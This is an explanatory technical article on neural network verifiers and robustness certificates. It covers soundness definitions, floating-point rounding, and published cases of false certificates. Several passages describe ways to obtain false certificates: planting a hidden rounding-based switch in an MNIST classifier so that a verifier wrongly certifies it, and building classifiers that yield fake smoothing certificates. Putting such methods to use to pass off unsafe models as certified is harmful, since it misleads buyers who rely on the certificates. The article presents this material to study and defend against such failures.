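# Soundness of Neural Network Verifiers and Independently Checkable Robustness Certificates

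## Robustness certificates and the programs that issue them

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a stated property of a neural network for every input in some set, or to find an input in the set on which the property fails. The most studied property is robustness to small changes. For example, an image classifier that labels a photograph "truck" should still label it "truck" when some pixels get slightly brighter or darker. Trained networks often lack this property. Changes too small for a person to notice can change the label, and an attacker can search for such changes. A verifier reasons mathematically about all allowed changes at once, and a successful run yields a robustness certificate, the statement that the network gives the same label to every input within a given distance, called the radius, of a given input.

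Certificates matter most to people who did not build the network. Suppose a vendor delivers an image classifier to a buyer, perhaps a defence ministry's procurement office, with a report that the classifier is certified robust on two thirds of a test set at radius 2/255. The buyer has the report and perhaps the network file. The vendor ran the verifier on its own machines, under settings it chose, and the verifier output a single word for each certified image.

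*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six classifiers trained to be easy to certify. One of them sorts the small colour pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset and labels 83.54% of the test pictures correctly. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, certified it on 66.04% of the test pictures at radius 2/255. A second network, trained for the wider radius of 8/255, labels only 57.19% correctly, and the certified share drops to 35.49%.

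The fractions refer to pixel brightness, which digital images usually record in steps from 0 to 255. At radius 2/255, each colour value may move by up to two steps in either direction. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such values, so up to 5^3072 different pictures lie within the radius. That number has more than 2,100 digits, so testing cannot cover them all.

### Local robustness and the margin

Take a classifier that computes a score for every class and answers with the class that scores highest. Write x* for the input in question, y for the label it receives, and ε for the radius. As Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, set out the problem, the classifier is robust at x* if

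every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε has the label y.

The double bars stand for distance. Verifiers most often use the largest change in any single coordinate, so the allowed inputs form a box centred on x* with sides of length 2ε.

Labels are awkward for a program that reasons about numbers, so verifiers work with a margin instead. Let s(x, c) be the score of class c on input x. The margin at x is the lead of y over its closest rival:

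m(x) = the smallest value of s(x, y) − s(x, c) over all classes c other than y.

A positive margin means that y has the highest score, with no tie. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, call a network robust at x* exactly when the minimum of m over the box is greater than zero. Szász and colleagues require only that the margin be at least zero, so a tie counts as robust. Under either definition, one extra layer at the end of the network can subtract the scores, and the verifier's task is then to determine how low this output can go over the box.

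The definition covers less than the phrase "certified robust" suggests. It applies to one input at a time, so a certificate for one photograph gives no information about the next. It also doesn't require y to be the correct label, so a classifier that labels every image "truck" is robust everywhere. Certified accuracy, the figure in the vendor's report, addresses this by counting only images that are both certified and correctly labeled. Finally, a box of small brightness changes excludes most of what happens to a camera in the field. Turning the camera slightly, for example, can change many pixels by far more than two steps.

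### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how verifiers work. Its neurons apply the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), the most common choice in verification research: a positive value passes through unchanged, and a negative value becomes zero. Both inputs, x₁ and x₂, range over [0, 1], which is the box with centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.5. The network computes

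h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

We can read m as the margin of class A, whose score is always 1.5, over class B, whose score is h₁ + h₂. At the centre both neurons give zero, so the margin is 1.5. Elsewhere at most one neuron is above zero, and h₁ + h₂ equals |x₁ − x₂|, which never exceeds 1. The true minimum of m is therefore 0.5, at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). Since this is positive, the network is robust over the whole box.

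Interval arithmetic, the crudest automatic method, misses this. It keeps one lower and one upper limit for each quantity. Over the box, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂ by the same reasoning. Subtracting both upper limits gives m ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which does not prove that m is positive. Because the method tracks each neuron's range separately, it allows h₁ and h₂ to both equal 1, which would require x₁ to exceed x₂ by 1 and x₂ to exceed x₁ by 1 at the same time.

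Straight lines preserve it. Write z for x₁ − x₂. The graph of ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises, so the line joining its two end points lies on or above it. For a neuron whose input runs from l (negative) to u (positive), that line gives

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The line and the bounds ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z enclose a triangle, so researchers call this step the triangle relaxation. With l = −1 and u = 1, it gives h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2. The second neuron has input −z, so h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels z and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. Therefore m ≥ 0.5, which completes the verifier's proof.

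Splitting into cases also works. If z ≥ 0, then h₁ = z and h₂ = 0, so m = 1.5 − z, which is at least 0.5. If z < 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −z, so m = 1.5 + z, which is again at least 0.5. The network is linear within each case, so its minimum over a range is easy to find.

### How verifiers reach a verdict

Bound propagation is the general form of the first two calculations. The program computes, layer by layer, limits that each neuron's value cannot exceed over the input set. Interval bounds take the least computation. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed that although these bounds can be quite weak for general networks, suitable training produces a network on which they are tight. The strongest tools of 2026 carry more information than intervals do. CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN,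 works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron with a linear bound in terms of the layer below until only the inputs remain. The program can then directly compute the minimum of the resulting linear function over a box. Where the calculation needs a lower bound on a neuron, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the program tunes α to get the best final result. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, propagate zonotopes instead, and NNV, from Vanderbilt University, propagates star sets. Both are geometric shapes that, like the linear bounds, record how neurons vary together.

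Bound propagation alone either proves robustness or is inconclusive. The interval result of −0.5 on the tiny network was inconclusive because the method was too coarse to rule out a counterexample, whether or not one existed. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how branch and bound handles such cases by dividing the problem. The verifier picks a neuron whose input could have either sign and creates two subproblems, one for each sign. It computes bounds for both, closes any subproblem whose lower bound is above zero, and splits the rest on another neuron. Once every such neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear in each subproblem, so the method always reaches an answer given unlimited time.

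Two details determine whether branch and bound is fast enough to use. The first is which neuron to split on, since each poor choice doubles the work for little gain. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a widely used rule that scores every candidate with a quick estimate, and a refinement that recomputes tighter bounds for a shortlist. The second is whether the bounding step uses the condition that the split adds. In the case z ≥ 0 of the tiny network, interval arithmetic on the original box still places x₂ − x₁ between −1 and 1 and allows h₂ = 1, so the split doesn't help. Older verifiers enforced the new condition with a linear-programming solver, which was slow. Wang and colleagues attached a non-negative multiplier to each split, the β in the tool's name, and included it in the backward pass. Every value of β gives a valid bound, so the program can search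 for a good one on a graphics processor. Their verifier ran up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear-programming solvers.

Most of the leading tools of 2026 combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, has its own graphics-processor version of the search. PyRAT splits the input box on small problems and the neurons on larger ones. The search can still take too long, because n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces. On the six classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions and ran out of time on 2,994, including one in seven of the questions about the worst network. A verifier can therefore also return "unknown" or "timeout", and an image with either result does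 not count as certified, whether or not a counterexample exists.

Solver-based methods write the network and the property as one set of constraints and use a solver to check whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique for problems that mix logical alternatives with arithmetic. It extended the simplex algorithm, the classical procedure for linear constraints, to handle ReLU neurons directly and split on one only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The verifier Marabou builds on this work. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines a search procedure from SMT solvers with bounds on the neurons' values.

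*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a form of the procedure that is easy to follow on the tiny network. The solver checks whether any input in the box gives m ≤ 0. It first ignores the ReLU equations, keeping only the linear constraints and interval limits, and finds a spurious solution, for example x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 with h₁ = h₂ = 1 and m = −0.5. Since ReLU(0) is 0, not 1, the solver rejects this solution and splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is inactive, h₁ = 0 and m is at least 0.5. If it is active, x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, which forces the second neuron to be inactive, and m is again at least 0.5. Neither case allows m ≤ 0, so no counterexample exists.

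Mixed-integer programming gets the same result by giving each neuron an on/off variable. For the first neuron, the constraints are h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z, h₁ ≤ a and h₁ ≤ z + 1 − a, where a must be 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 forces h₁ = z, and setting a = 0 forces h₁ = 0. If the solver temporarily lets a take fractional values, the constraints only guarantee h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2, as in the triangle relaxation. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi handle these problems well when the network is small, and both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck include a mixed-integer mode.

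The three approaches have largely converged. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer find in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum and Marabou share the same basic structure of splitting and bounding. The tools still differ a great deal in what they can prove. Troxell and colleagues built 14 robust networks from opposed pairs of neurons, with pre-activations w·x plus a constant and −w·x plus another constant. This construction is a scaled-up variant of the pair h₁ and h₂. With ten minutes per network, PyRAT certified all 14, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two.

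### What comes with the verdict

Verifiers report their results in solver terms. Each query describes a counterexample, so "sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, and "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that none exists. An unsat result therefore certifies robustness.

The two verdicts come with different evidence. Suppose the constant in the tiny network were 0.8 instead of 1.5. A verifier would answer sat and supply an input, say (1, 0). Anyone can run that input through the network, get h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and see that the margin is −0.2. This check works however the verifier found the input, even if its code is full of mistakes. When two tools disagree, the organisers of VNN-COMP therefore place the burden of proof on the one that answered sat and run its counterexample through a standard program for executing networks.

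With the constant set back to 1.5, the verifier returns unsat, so there is no counterexample to run. Evaluating the network at a million points in the box would give a positive margin each time but leave the rest of the box unchecked. A reader can redo the argument for two neurons on paper, but the argument for an image classifier may involve hundreds of cases, each with bounds on thousands of neurons, and an ordinary verifier discards it after printing the verdict. Running a second verifier helps somewhat, but it repeats the whole search, and the two tools may share code. For example, SuperSimple, a baseline entrant in the 2026 competition, takes its bound propagation from the same library as α,β-CROWN.

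Part of the asymmetry comes from the problem itself. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even for simple properties of ReLU networks. In an NP problem, every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and here the counterexample is that proof. Nobody knows a general way to give every "no" a similarly short proof. If every unsat verdict had one, NP would equal coNP, which complexity theorists widely believe to be false. Evidence for unsat may therefore be very long in the worst case, though it is manageable for many practical problems.

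The certificate also has to come from the verifier, because the reasoning exists only while the search is running. Isac and colleagues modified Marabou to record each split and, for each case at the end of the search, a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction (a Farkas certificate). On the tiny network, such a record would hold one split on the sign of z and a line of arithmetic for each side. A much simpler program can then check the record without repeating the search. As Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, people then need to establish the correctness of the checker instead of the verifier.

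Few certificates come with such a record. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN returned unsat 1,982 times, and the rules did not require a proof for any of them. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory unsat proofs as a longer-term goal. Without a proof, an acquirer who accepts "certified robust at radius 2/255" relies on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. According to Duong and colleagues, today's leading verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code.

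## What it means for a verifier to be sound

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it reports every true property as proved. For robustness at an input x*, Szász and colleagues let the verifier answer true, false or unknown. The verifier is then sound if the network is robust at x* whenever the answer is true, and complete if the answer is true whenever the network is robust at x*. Solvers report the answer "true" as unsat.

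Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound because it never reports anything as proved. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls a program that certifies no input "vacuous". A program that searches for a counterexample and answers "unsat" when it finds none is complete, because it answers "unsat" whenever no counterexample exists. It is unsound because it may miss a counterexample that does exist.

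Real tools can come close to the vacuous case. GPUPoly, a verifier that runs on graphics processors, has a setting meant to cover networks that compute with 32-bit numbers. On four of the five networks Murray tried, this setting certified at most 0.02% of the test images with the correct label.

Papers define "complete" differently. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) requires that a complete verifier never answer "unknown" and never report a violation that doesn't exist. A tool that proves every true property but answers "unknown" about false ones is therefore complete only by Szász and colleagues' definition. The two definitions agree on soundness.

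### Three claims under one word

Both definitions rest on the phrase "the network is robust", which leaves open what "the network" is. It may be the real-number model, meaning the mathematical function computed with exact real numbers. It may also be the deployed network, which runs with a particular number format, order of operations, software library and chip. Researchers use "sound" for three different claims:

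- (a) The algorithm claim: on paper, with exact arithmetic, the method never proves a false property of the real-number model.
- (b) The program claim: the program, which computes with rounded numbers, never reports a false property of the real-number model as proved.
- (c) The deployment claim: whatever the program reports as proved is true of the deployed network.

The evidence for the algorithm claim is a mathematical proof, like the one for the triangle relaxation. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) automates such proofs. Its procedure, ProveSound, uses an SMT solver to check a verifier's bounding rules on a symbolic network that represents all concrete networks up to a certain size.

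Some methods fail even at this stage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues that uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. The certifier multiplies this constant by the radius and certifies the input if the margin is larger than the result. It calculates the constant by estimating how much each layer can stretch its input, but its estimates approach the true values from below. They can therefore be too small, which can make the certified radius too large.

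Rounding errors can make a program unsound even when the algorithm it implements is sound. Liu and colleagues describe every method in their survey as sound, including Reluplex, Planet and Sherlock, but exclude floating-point arithmetic from their scope. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) calls the same three tools unsound because they rely on linear-programming solvers that compute in floating point. These judgements are compatible because the survey assesses the algorithms rather than the programs that implement them.

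The claim about the program fails even for a network with two weights. Tobler and colleagues built one using t, the smallest number that the 32-bit format float32 stores at full precision (about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸). The network has one input x and gives the two classes the scores t·x and −t·x. Positive inputs therefore go to the first class and negative inputs to the second, so the input 0 is not robust at any radius above zero. The correct Lipschitz constant is 2t, but Leino's program computed 0, presumably because float32 rounds the square of so small a number to zero. A constant of 0 implies that changing the input never changes the scores, so the program certified every output at every radius.

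Developers have two main remedies for rounding error. They can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the true value stays between them, or they can avoid rounding. Tobler and colleagues avoided it by writing a certifier that computes with exact fractions. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs about the code itself. Their proof covers both rounding and programming errors, either of which can make the program claim false.

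### One formula for each network

Szász and colleagues write the verification problem once for the real-number model and once for the deployed network. Let f(x) be the list of leads that the label y has over each rival class, computed exactly. Robustness of the real-number model at x* is the statement

f(x) ≥ 0 for every real x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε.

For the deployed network, let E stand for the whole environment: number format, rounding, order of operations, software and hardware. Let r(x; E) be the set of all outputs that the network can produce on x in that environment. The statement becomes

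z ≥ 0 for every representable x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε and every z in r(x; E).

The input region is smaller on a computer, because it contains only the inputs that the number format can represent. The function is also different, because the weights may have no exact representation and nearly every operation rounds. A single input can also have a set of possible outputs, because floating-point addition can give different results in different orders, and parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

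The standard file formats describe the first problem much better than the second. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that an ONNX file does not contain enough detail to determine what the running network computes, so a certificate that refers only to an ONNX file leaves E unspecified.

Szász and colleagues call the program claim "theoretical soundness" and the deployment claim "practical soundness". Few tools offer practical soundness. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations, so they support only the algorithm claim. PyRAT's developers state in their entry for the 2026 competition that the tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Murray's method aims at the deployment claim. It comes with a theorem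 that the label stays the same for every representable input within the radius, provided the network is of a simple type and each operation follows the rounding rules of the common floating-point standard.

### Correct about one network, wrong about the other

Neither the deployment claim nor the program claim implies the other, as two artificial networks show. Both networks use float32, which stores every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly but only even numbers just above that. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 falls halfway between two storable numbers, and the usual rounding rule rounds it down to 2²⁴.

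Let the first network ignore its input and compute the margin of class A over class B as

1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ − 1.

The exact value is 1, so A wins on every input. A verifier that adds from left to right gets 2, then 16,777,218, then 2, then 1. No step needs rounding, so the verifier's bound is exact and the program claim holds. Suppose the deployed network starts with the large number instead. Adding each 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again because of rounding. Subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0, and subtracting 1 leaves −1. The deployed network therefore answers B on every input, even though the verifier computed its bound correctly. Szász and colleagues use a sum of this kind to prove that interval arithmetic, even with careful rounding, can miss values that a deployed network produces.

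Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would also give 1. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that their certifier has this gap, because its specification describes a network that computes with real numbers.

For the reverse case, let the margin be

−2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁴ + 0.5.

The exact value is −0.5, so B wins in the real-number model. A chip that adds from left to right in float32 rounds the first sum to −2²⁴, gets 0 at the next step and ends at 0.5, so A wins on the chip. A tool can verify by running the deployed network on every representable input, which is feasible when the input is, say, one pixel with 256 possible values. If the chip always adds in this order, the tool correctly reports that A wins on every input, but the same report is false for the real-number model.

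Such mismatches also affect sat verdicts. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that on some competition benchmarks, counterexamples from real-number verifiers may not hold for a floating-point implementation of the same network.

A single verifier can be sound for both the exact network and the deployed one. Szász and colleagues prove that if the deployed network always adds in one known order, and the verifier does interval arithmetic in the same order and number format, the resulting interval contains both the exact value and the value the deployed network computes.

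### Verdicts based on samples

SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, treats the network as a black box. It evaluates the network at well-spread sample points, uses optimisation routines to look for more extreme outputs near promising points, and reports unsat if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its own description, in both *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

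Even the algorithm claim fails for SobolBox, because the lowest sampled margin can never be below the true minimum, whereas a proof needs a lower bound on that minimum. For example, three ReLU neurons can make a margin that equals 1 on the interval [0, 1] except for a dip to −1 that is 0.0001 wide. A thousand evenly spaced samples lie about 0.001 apart and will most likely miss the dip. The margin is flat around the dip, so its gradient there does not guide an optimiser towards it.

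Randomized smoothing, which Tobler and colleagues list among the techniques for certified robustness, also works from samples, but a theorem connects the samples to the whole region. The method turns a network into a new classifier that labels a picture by adding random noise to many copies and taking the label the network returns most often. Let p be the probability that the network labels a noisy copy "truck", and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If p is above one half, the new classifier's ideal answer stays "truck" within a straight-line distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) of the original picture, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

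The exact value of p is unknown, so the program estimates a lower limit. Suppose that all of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "truck". If p were below 0.9931, the probability of this result would be less than 0.001. The program therefore takes 0.9931 as its lower limit and, with σ = 0.5, certifies a radius of about 1.23. The certificate may still be false, because the result may have been due to chance, but for any given input the probability of this is at most 0.001. Over 10,000 inputs, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten.

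That is a declared error rate, so an occasional false certificate is consistent with the method's guarantee, but failing more often than stated would violate it. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on verification in general, calls a verifier "probabilistically sound" if it is sound with high probability. A vendor who quoted the radius without the 0.001 would misreport the guarantee. A bare "unsat" can also mislead in practice, because it doesn't include an error rate. NNV, for example, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and SobolBox's "high-confidence" comes with no number.

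### A sound tool and a true verdict

Soundness concerns every query a verifier could be given, so an unsound verifier can still give a true verdict on some queries, even through a faulty calculation. For example, a bug might make a verifier ignore the second neuron in the earlier tiny network, whose margin is m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. Since h₁ is at most 1, the verifier calculates m ≥ 0.5 and reports unsat. This verdict is true, and 0.5 happens to be the exact minimum. If the weight on the second neuron is doubled, the margin becomes m = 1.5 − h₁ − 2h₂. The verifier again calculates m ≥ 0.5 and reports unsat, but this verdict is false because the margin is −0.5 at the corner (0, 1).

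Under the definition of Szász and colleagues, only the second verdict counts against the tool. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) has a stricter definition, under which a sound verifier produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs, so the first verdict also counts against the tool. The difference matters when verifiers output proofs, because a proof checker should reject the derivation for the first network even though the network is robust. The rejection leaves the verdict unsupported but does not show that it is false.

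Murray's tests of the certifier by Tobler and colleagues show that an unsound verifier can still issue many certificates that a search fails to refute. The certifier is unsound for networks that run in float32, because Murray found false certificates at extremely small radii. At the usual radii, however, a search found no false certificate for any test image on three ordinarily trained networks. Murray then altered the weights of one network to magnify its rounding errors. The certifier still certified 9,549 test images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates.

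A buyer of the CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier has a narrower question than the tool developer, namely whether the classifier's 6,604 certificates are true of the network that will run on the buyer's hardware. A verifier that satisfied the deployment claim for that hardware would be enough, but the buyer doesn't need one, because a verifier's errors on other networks don't affect these certificates.

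A verifier's good record on other networks is weak evidence for a buyer, because the vendor chose the network. Murray's altered weights show that someone who controls the weights can produce a network on which a normally reliable verifier fails. Evidence attached to each verdict avoids this problem, because the buyer can check it regardless of how the network and verdict were produced. Such evidence usually concerns the real-number model, so the buyer also needs an argument that the result holds for the deployed network.

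## Rounding errors inside the verifier

Rounding alone can break the program claim. A processor stores only a fixed number of digits, about seven significant decimal digits in float32 and about sixteen in the 64-bit format float64, so the last digit of a result can be too high or too low. This error is harmless in most computations, but it makes a lower bound invalid if it raises the bound above the quantity it is meant to bound.

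Suppose a verifier stores numbers to only two decimal places. Class B always scores 0.02, and class A's score is the sum of three neurons that can all fall to 0.006 on the same input. A's score can then drop to 0.018, so B can win. Processors normally round to the nearest number they can store, so each 0.006 becomes 0.01. The verifier adds these to get 0.03, calculates that A leads by at least 0.01, and incorrectly reports unsat.

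Outward rounding, which moves lower limits down and upper limits up, prevents this mistake. Each 0.006 becomes 0, so the lower bound on A's lead is −0.02 and the verifier issues no certificate. However, outward rounding can also stop the verifier from certifying a result that is true. If B scored only 0.01, A would always win by at least 0.008, but the outward-rounded bound would be −0.01 and the verifier would have to return "unknown".

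Rounding errors in real formats are much smaller. In float64, rounding changes the result of one operation by at most about one part in 10¹⁶. But a classifier may need millions of operations for one image, and later layers multiply the errors of earlier ones.

### Solver tolerances and large weights

Many verifiers pass part of the work to an optimisation solver, which adds a second source of error. A solver such as Gurobi computes in floating point and treats a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below a tolerance, by default 10⁻⁶. A large weight in a later layer can magnify that violation.

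Let a neuron compute h = ReLU(x − 0.999999) for x between 0 and 1, and let the margin be m = 5 − 10⁷h. At x = 1, h is 10⁻⁶ and the margin is −5, so the network is not robust. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ may still accept that x − 0.999999 never rises above zero. Verifiers often check this first, because they can delete a neuron that is always inactive. Deleting this one makes the computed margin 5 everywhere, an error of 10 at x = 1, and the verifier returns unsat.

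Tolerances can also cause the opposite mistake, a false counterexample, when the solver accepts a point that slightly violates the network's equations. Running the network on that input reveals the error.

### A robustness figure of 4.38% where the truth was 100%

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented false verdicts from two verifiers on inputs that lie almost exactly one radius from the decision boundary, where a tiny error is enough to change the answer. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues were the first to show that a complete verifier's answer can differ radically from a network's actual robustness.

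They targeted MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They built small networks in which two huge numbers should cancel and leave 1, much like the sums with 2²⁴ above. Some inputs belonged to each class, so the correct answer was sat. They tried 8,500 parameter settings with three solvers: the commercial Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source GLPK. MIPVerify returned unsat every time because rounding inside the solvers lost the 1.

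Zombori and colleagues then added such a component, as a hidden switch, to a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A small change to the image, well within the radius of 0.1 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1), turns the switch on and changes the label. MIPVerify with Gurobi reported that an attacker could cause an error on 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the unaltered classifier, when the true figure was 100%. Accuracy on the test images stayed at 98.11%, so ordinary testing would also have missed the switch.

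The verdicts were false for both the real-number model and the running network, since the cancellation gives 1 in both. This was therefore a failure of the program claim, which better knowledge of the deployed network would not have fixed.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues proposed changing every weight by a tiny random amount. This has no visible effect on an ordinary network, but the two huge numbers no longer cancel exactly and instead leave a remainder far larger than 1, with a random sign. In about half the cases the switch stops working, and in the rest it still works but no longer depends on the lost 1, so the verifier can detect it. With changes of one part in a billion, MIPVerify found the problem on 98.3% of the test images.

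The defence requires a buyer either to repeat the verification with several random changes or to accept the changed network in place of the one the vendor submitted. It also addresses only this attack. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible, and conclude that a reliable verifier has to account for every detail of how the network computes.

### Wrong verdicts without a planted switch

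Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for errors on networks without hidden components. They moved each MNIST image towards another class in small steps until its label changed, then ran a verifier on the original image with a radius of exactly the distance travelled. A sound verifier should not certify the image at that radius. β-CROWN certified 53 of 2,078 images (2.6%) on a network with a single hidden neuron. A Gurobi-based verifier certified 1,531 of 9,671 (15.83%) on an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden neurons.

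These rates probably overstate the verifiers' errors, because the program that measured the distance also rounded. If the measured distance was slightly too short, the certification may have been correct. Jin and colleagues checked this for linear classifiers by counting only counterexamples that provably lay within the radius. The highest success rate among 45 classifiers then fell from 23.24% to 0.16%. They did not apply the stricter count to neural networks.

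More recent tools have also given wrong answers. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) presents JET, a solver that rounds outward on both CPUs and GPUs, and compares it with four established verifiers. The comparison used nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark of 100 small networks with known answers, and allowed five minutes for each problem. Tsao and Talbot switched off the quick search for counterexamples that most verifiers run first, because it can settle a problem before the proving code runs and so hide a fault in that code.

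| Verifier | Processor | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | ordinary | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | graphics | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | either | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | ordinary | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT | graphics | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | ordinary | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | either | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All five wrong verdicts were unsat, but other tools found counterexamples for those networks. Nine problems are too few to estimate an error rate, and the settings were unusual. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN used a mixed-integer solver and a counterexample search, and it made no mistakes on this benchmark. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to floating-point arithmetic but did not trace any to a particular rounding step, so an ordinary bug could also be responsible.

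They also compared Gurobi with IBEX, a solver that rounds outward, on a set of equations in six unknown angles. Three of Gurobi's values fell outside the intervals IBEX computed, by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. These differences confirm that Gurobi's answers are approximate, but they are far below its tolerance, so they provide little evidence about verification.

### Smoothing certificates

Randomized smoothing places few requirements on the network, but its certificates can also fail in floating point. Jin and colleagues reported counterexamples within the certified radius for up to 21.11% of MNIST images, although the method's declared error rate was 0.1%.

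Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce this result and suggested that chance might explain it. A smoothed classifier's answer is a majority vote over noisy copies, so a narrow vote for the wrong class may be due to chance. The attack also tried many candidates per image, so it had many opportunities to find such a vote. The rate fell from 21.11% with 100 copies to 4.79% with 10,000 copies at the same noise level, which is consistent with this explanation.

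Voráček and Hein found a different failure, in an assumption of the theorem behind smoothing. Smoothing supports conclusions about neighbouring pictures because, in exact arithmetic, any noisy copy of one picture could also be a noisy copy of its neighbour. But in floating point, adding noise rounds off the last digits in a way that depends on the original pixel value, so the noisy copy retains information about the original picture. They calculated that for a typical CIFAR-10 picture, there is another picture that differs by at most 2/255 in each value and could have produced the same noisy copy with a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

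They then wrote a simple classifier that responds to this trace. With 100,000 samples, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around one point, but a point 0.82 away receives a different answer. A larger version sorted CIFAR-10 images into two classes. Smoothing certified a radius of 3 for each of 1,000 test images, but every image had a counterexample within distance 1. Voráček and Hein warn that a company could use this method to obtain fake certificates on a test set it knows in advance.

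The remedy is to round the noisy image to a fixed grid of brightness values and to sample the grid values directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, so that rounding leaves no trace. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image then takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 if the program reuses the same noise for all images, and 31.70 seconds if it draws fresh noise for each. The certified shares hardly changed on ordinary classifiers, and the false radius of 1.26 shrank to a correct 0.6.

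The repaired method still assumes a fair source of random numbers. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) considers attacks on smoothing through the random-number generator. Newer work on smoothing does not always account for rounding. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), for example, describes its confidence statements as "mathematical real-arithmetic statements".

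### Remedies and what they cost

Jin and colleagues showed that subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius cannot correct for rounding error in all networks, because the error grows with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. They constructed linear classifiers whose computed radius was wrong by as much as 1,000.

Outward rounding adapts the error margin to the calculation. Jin and colleagues proved that if every step of a sound method rounds outward, the final radius is sound. Their attack on random linear classifiers had succeeded about half the time, but it never succeeded after this change. They did not test the change on neural networks.

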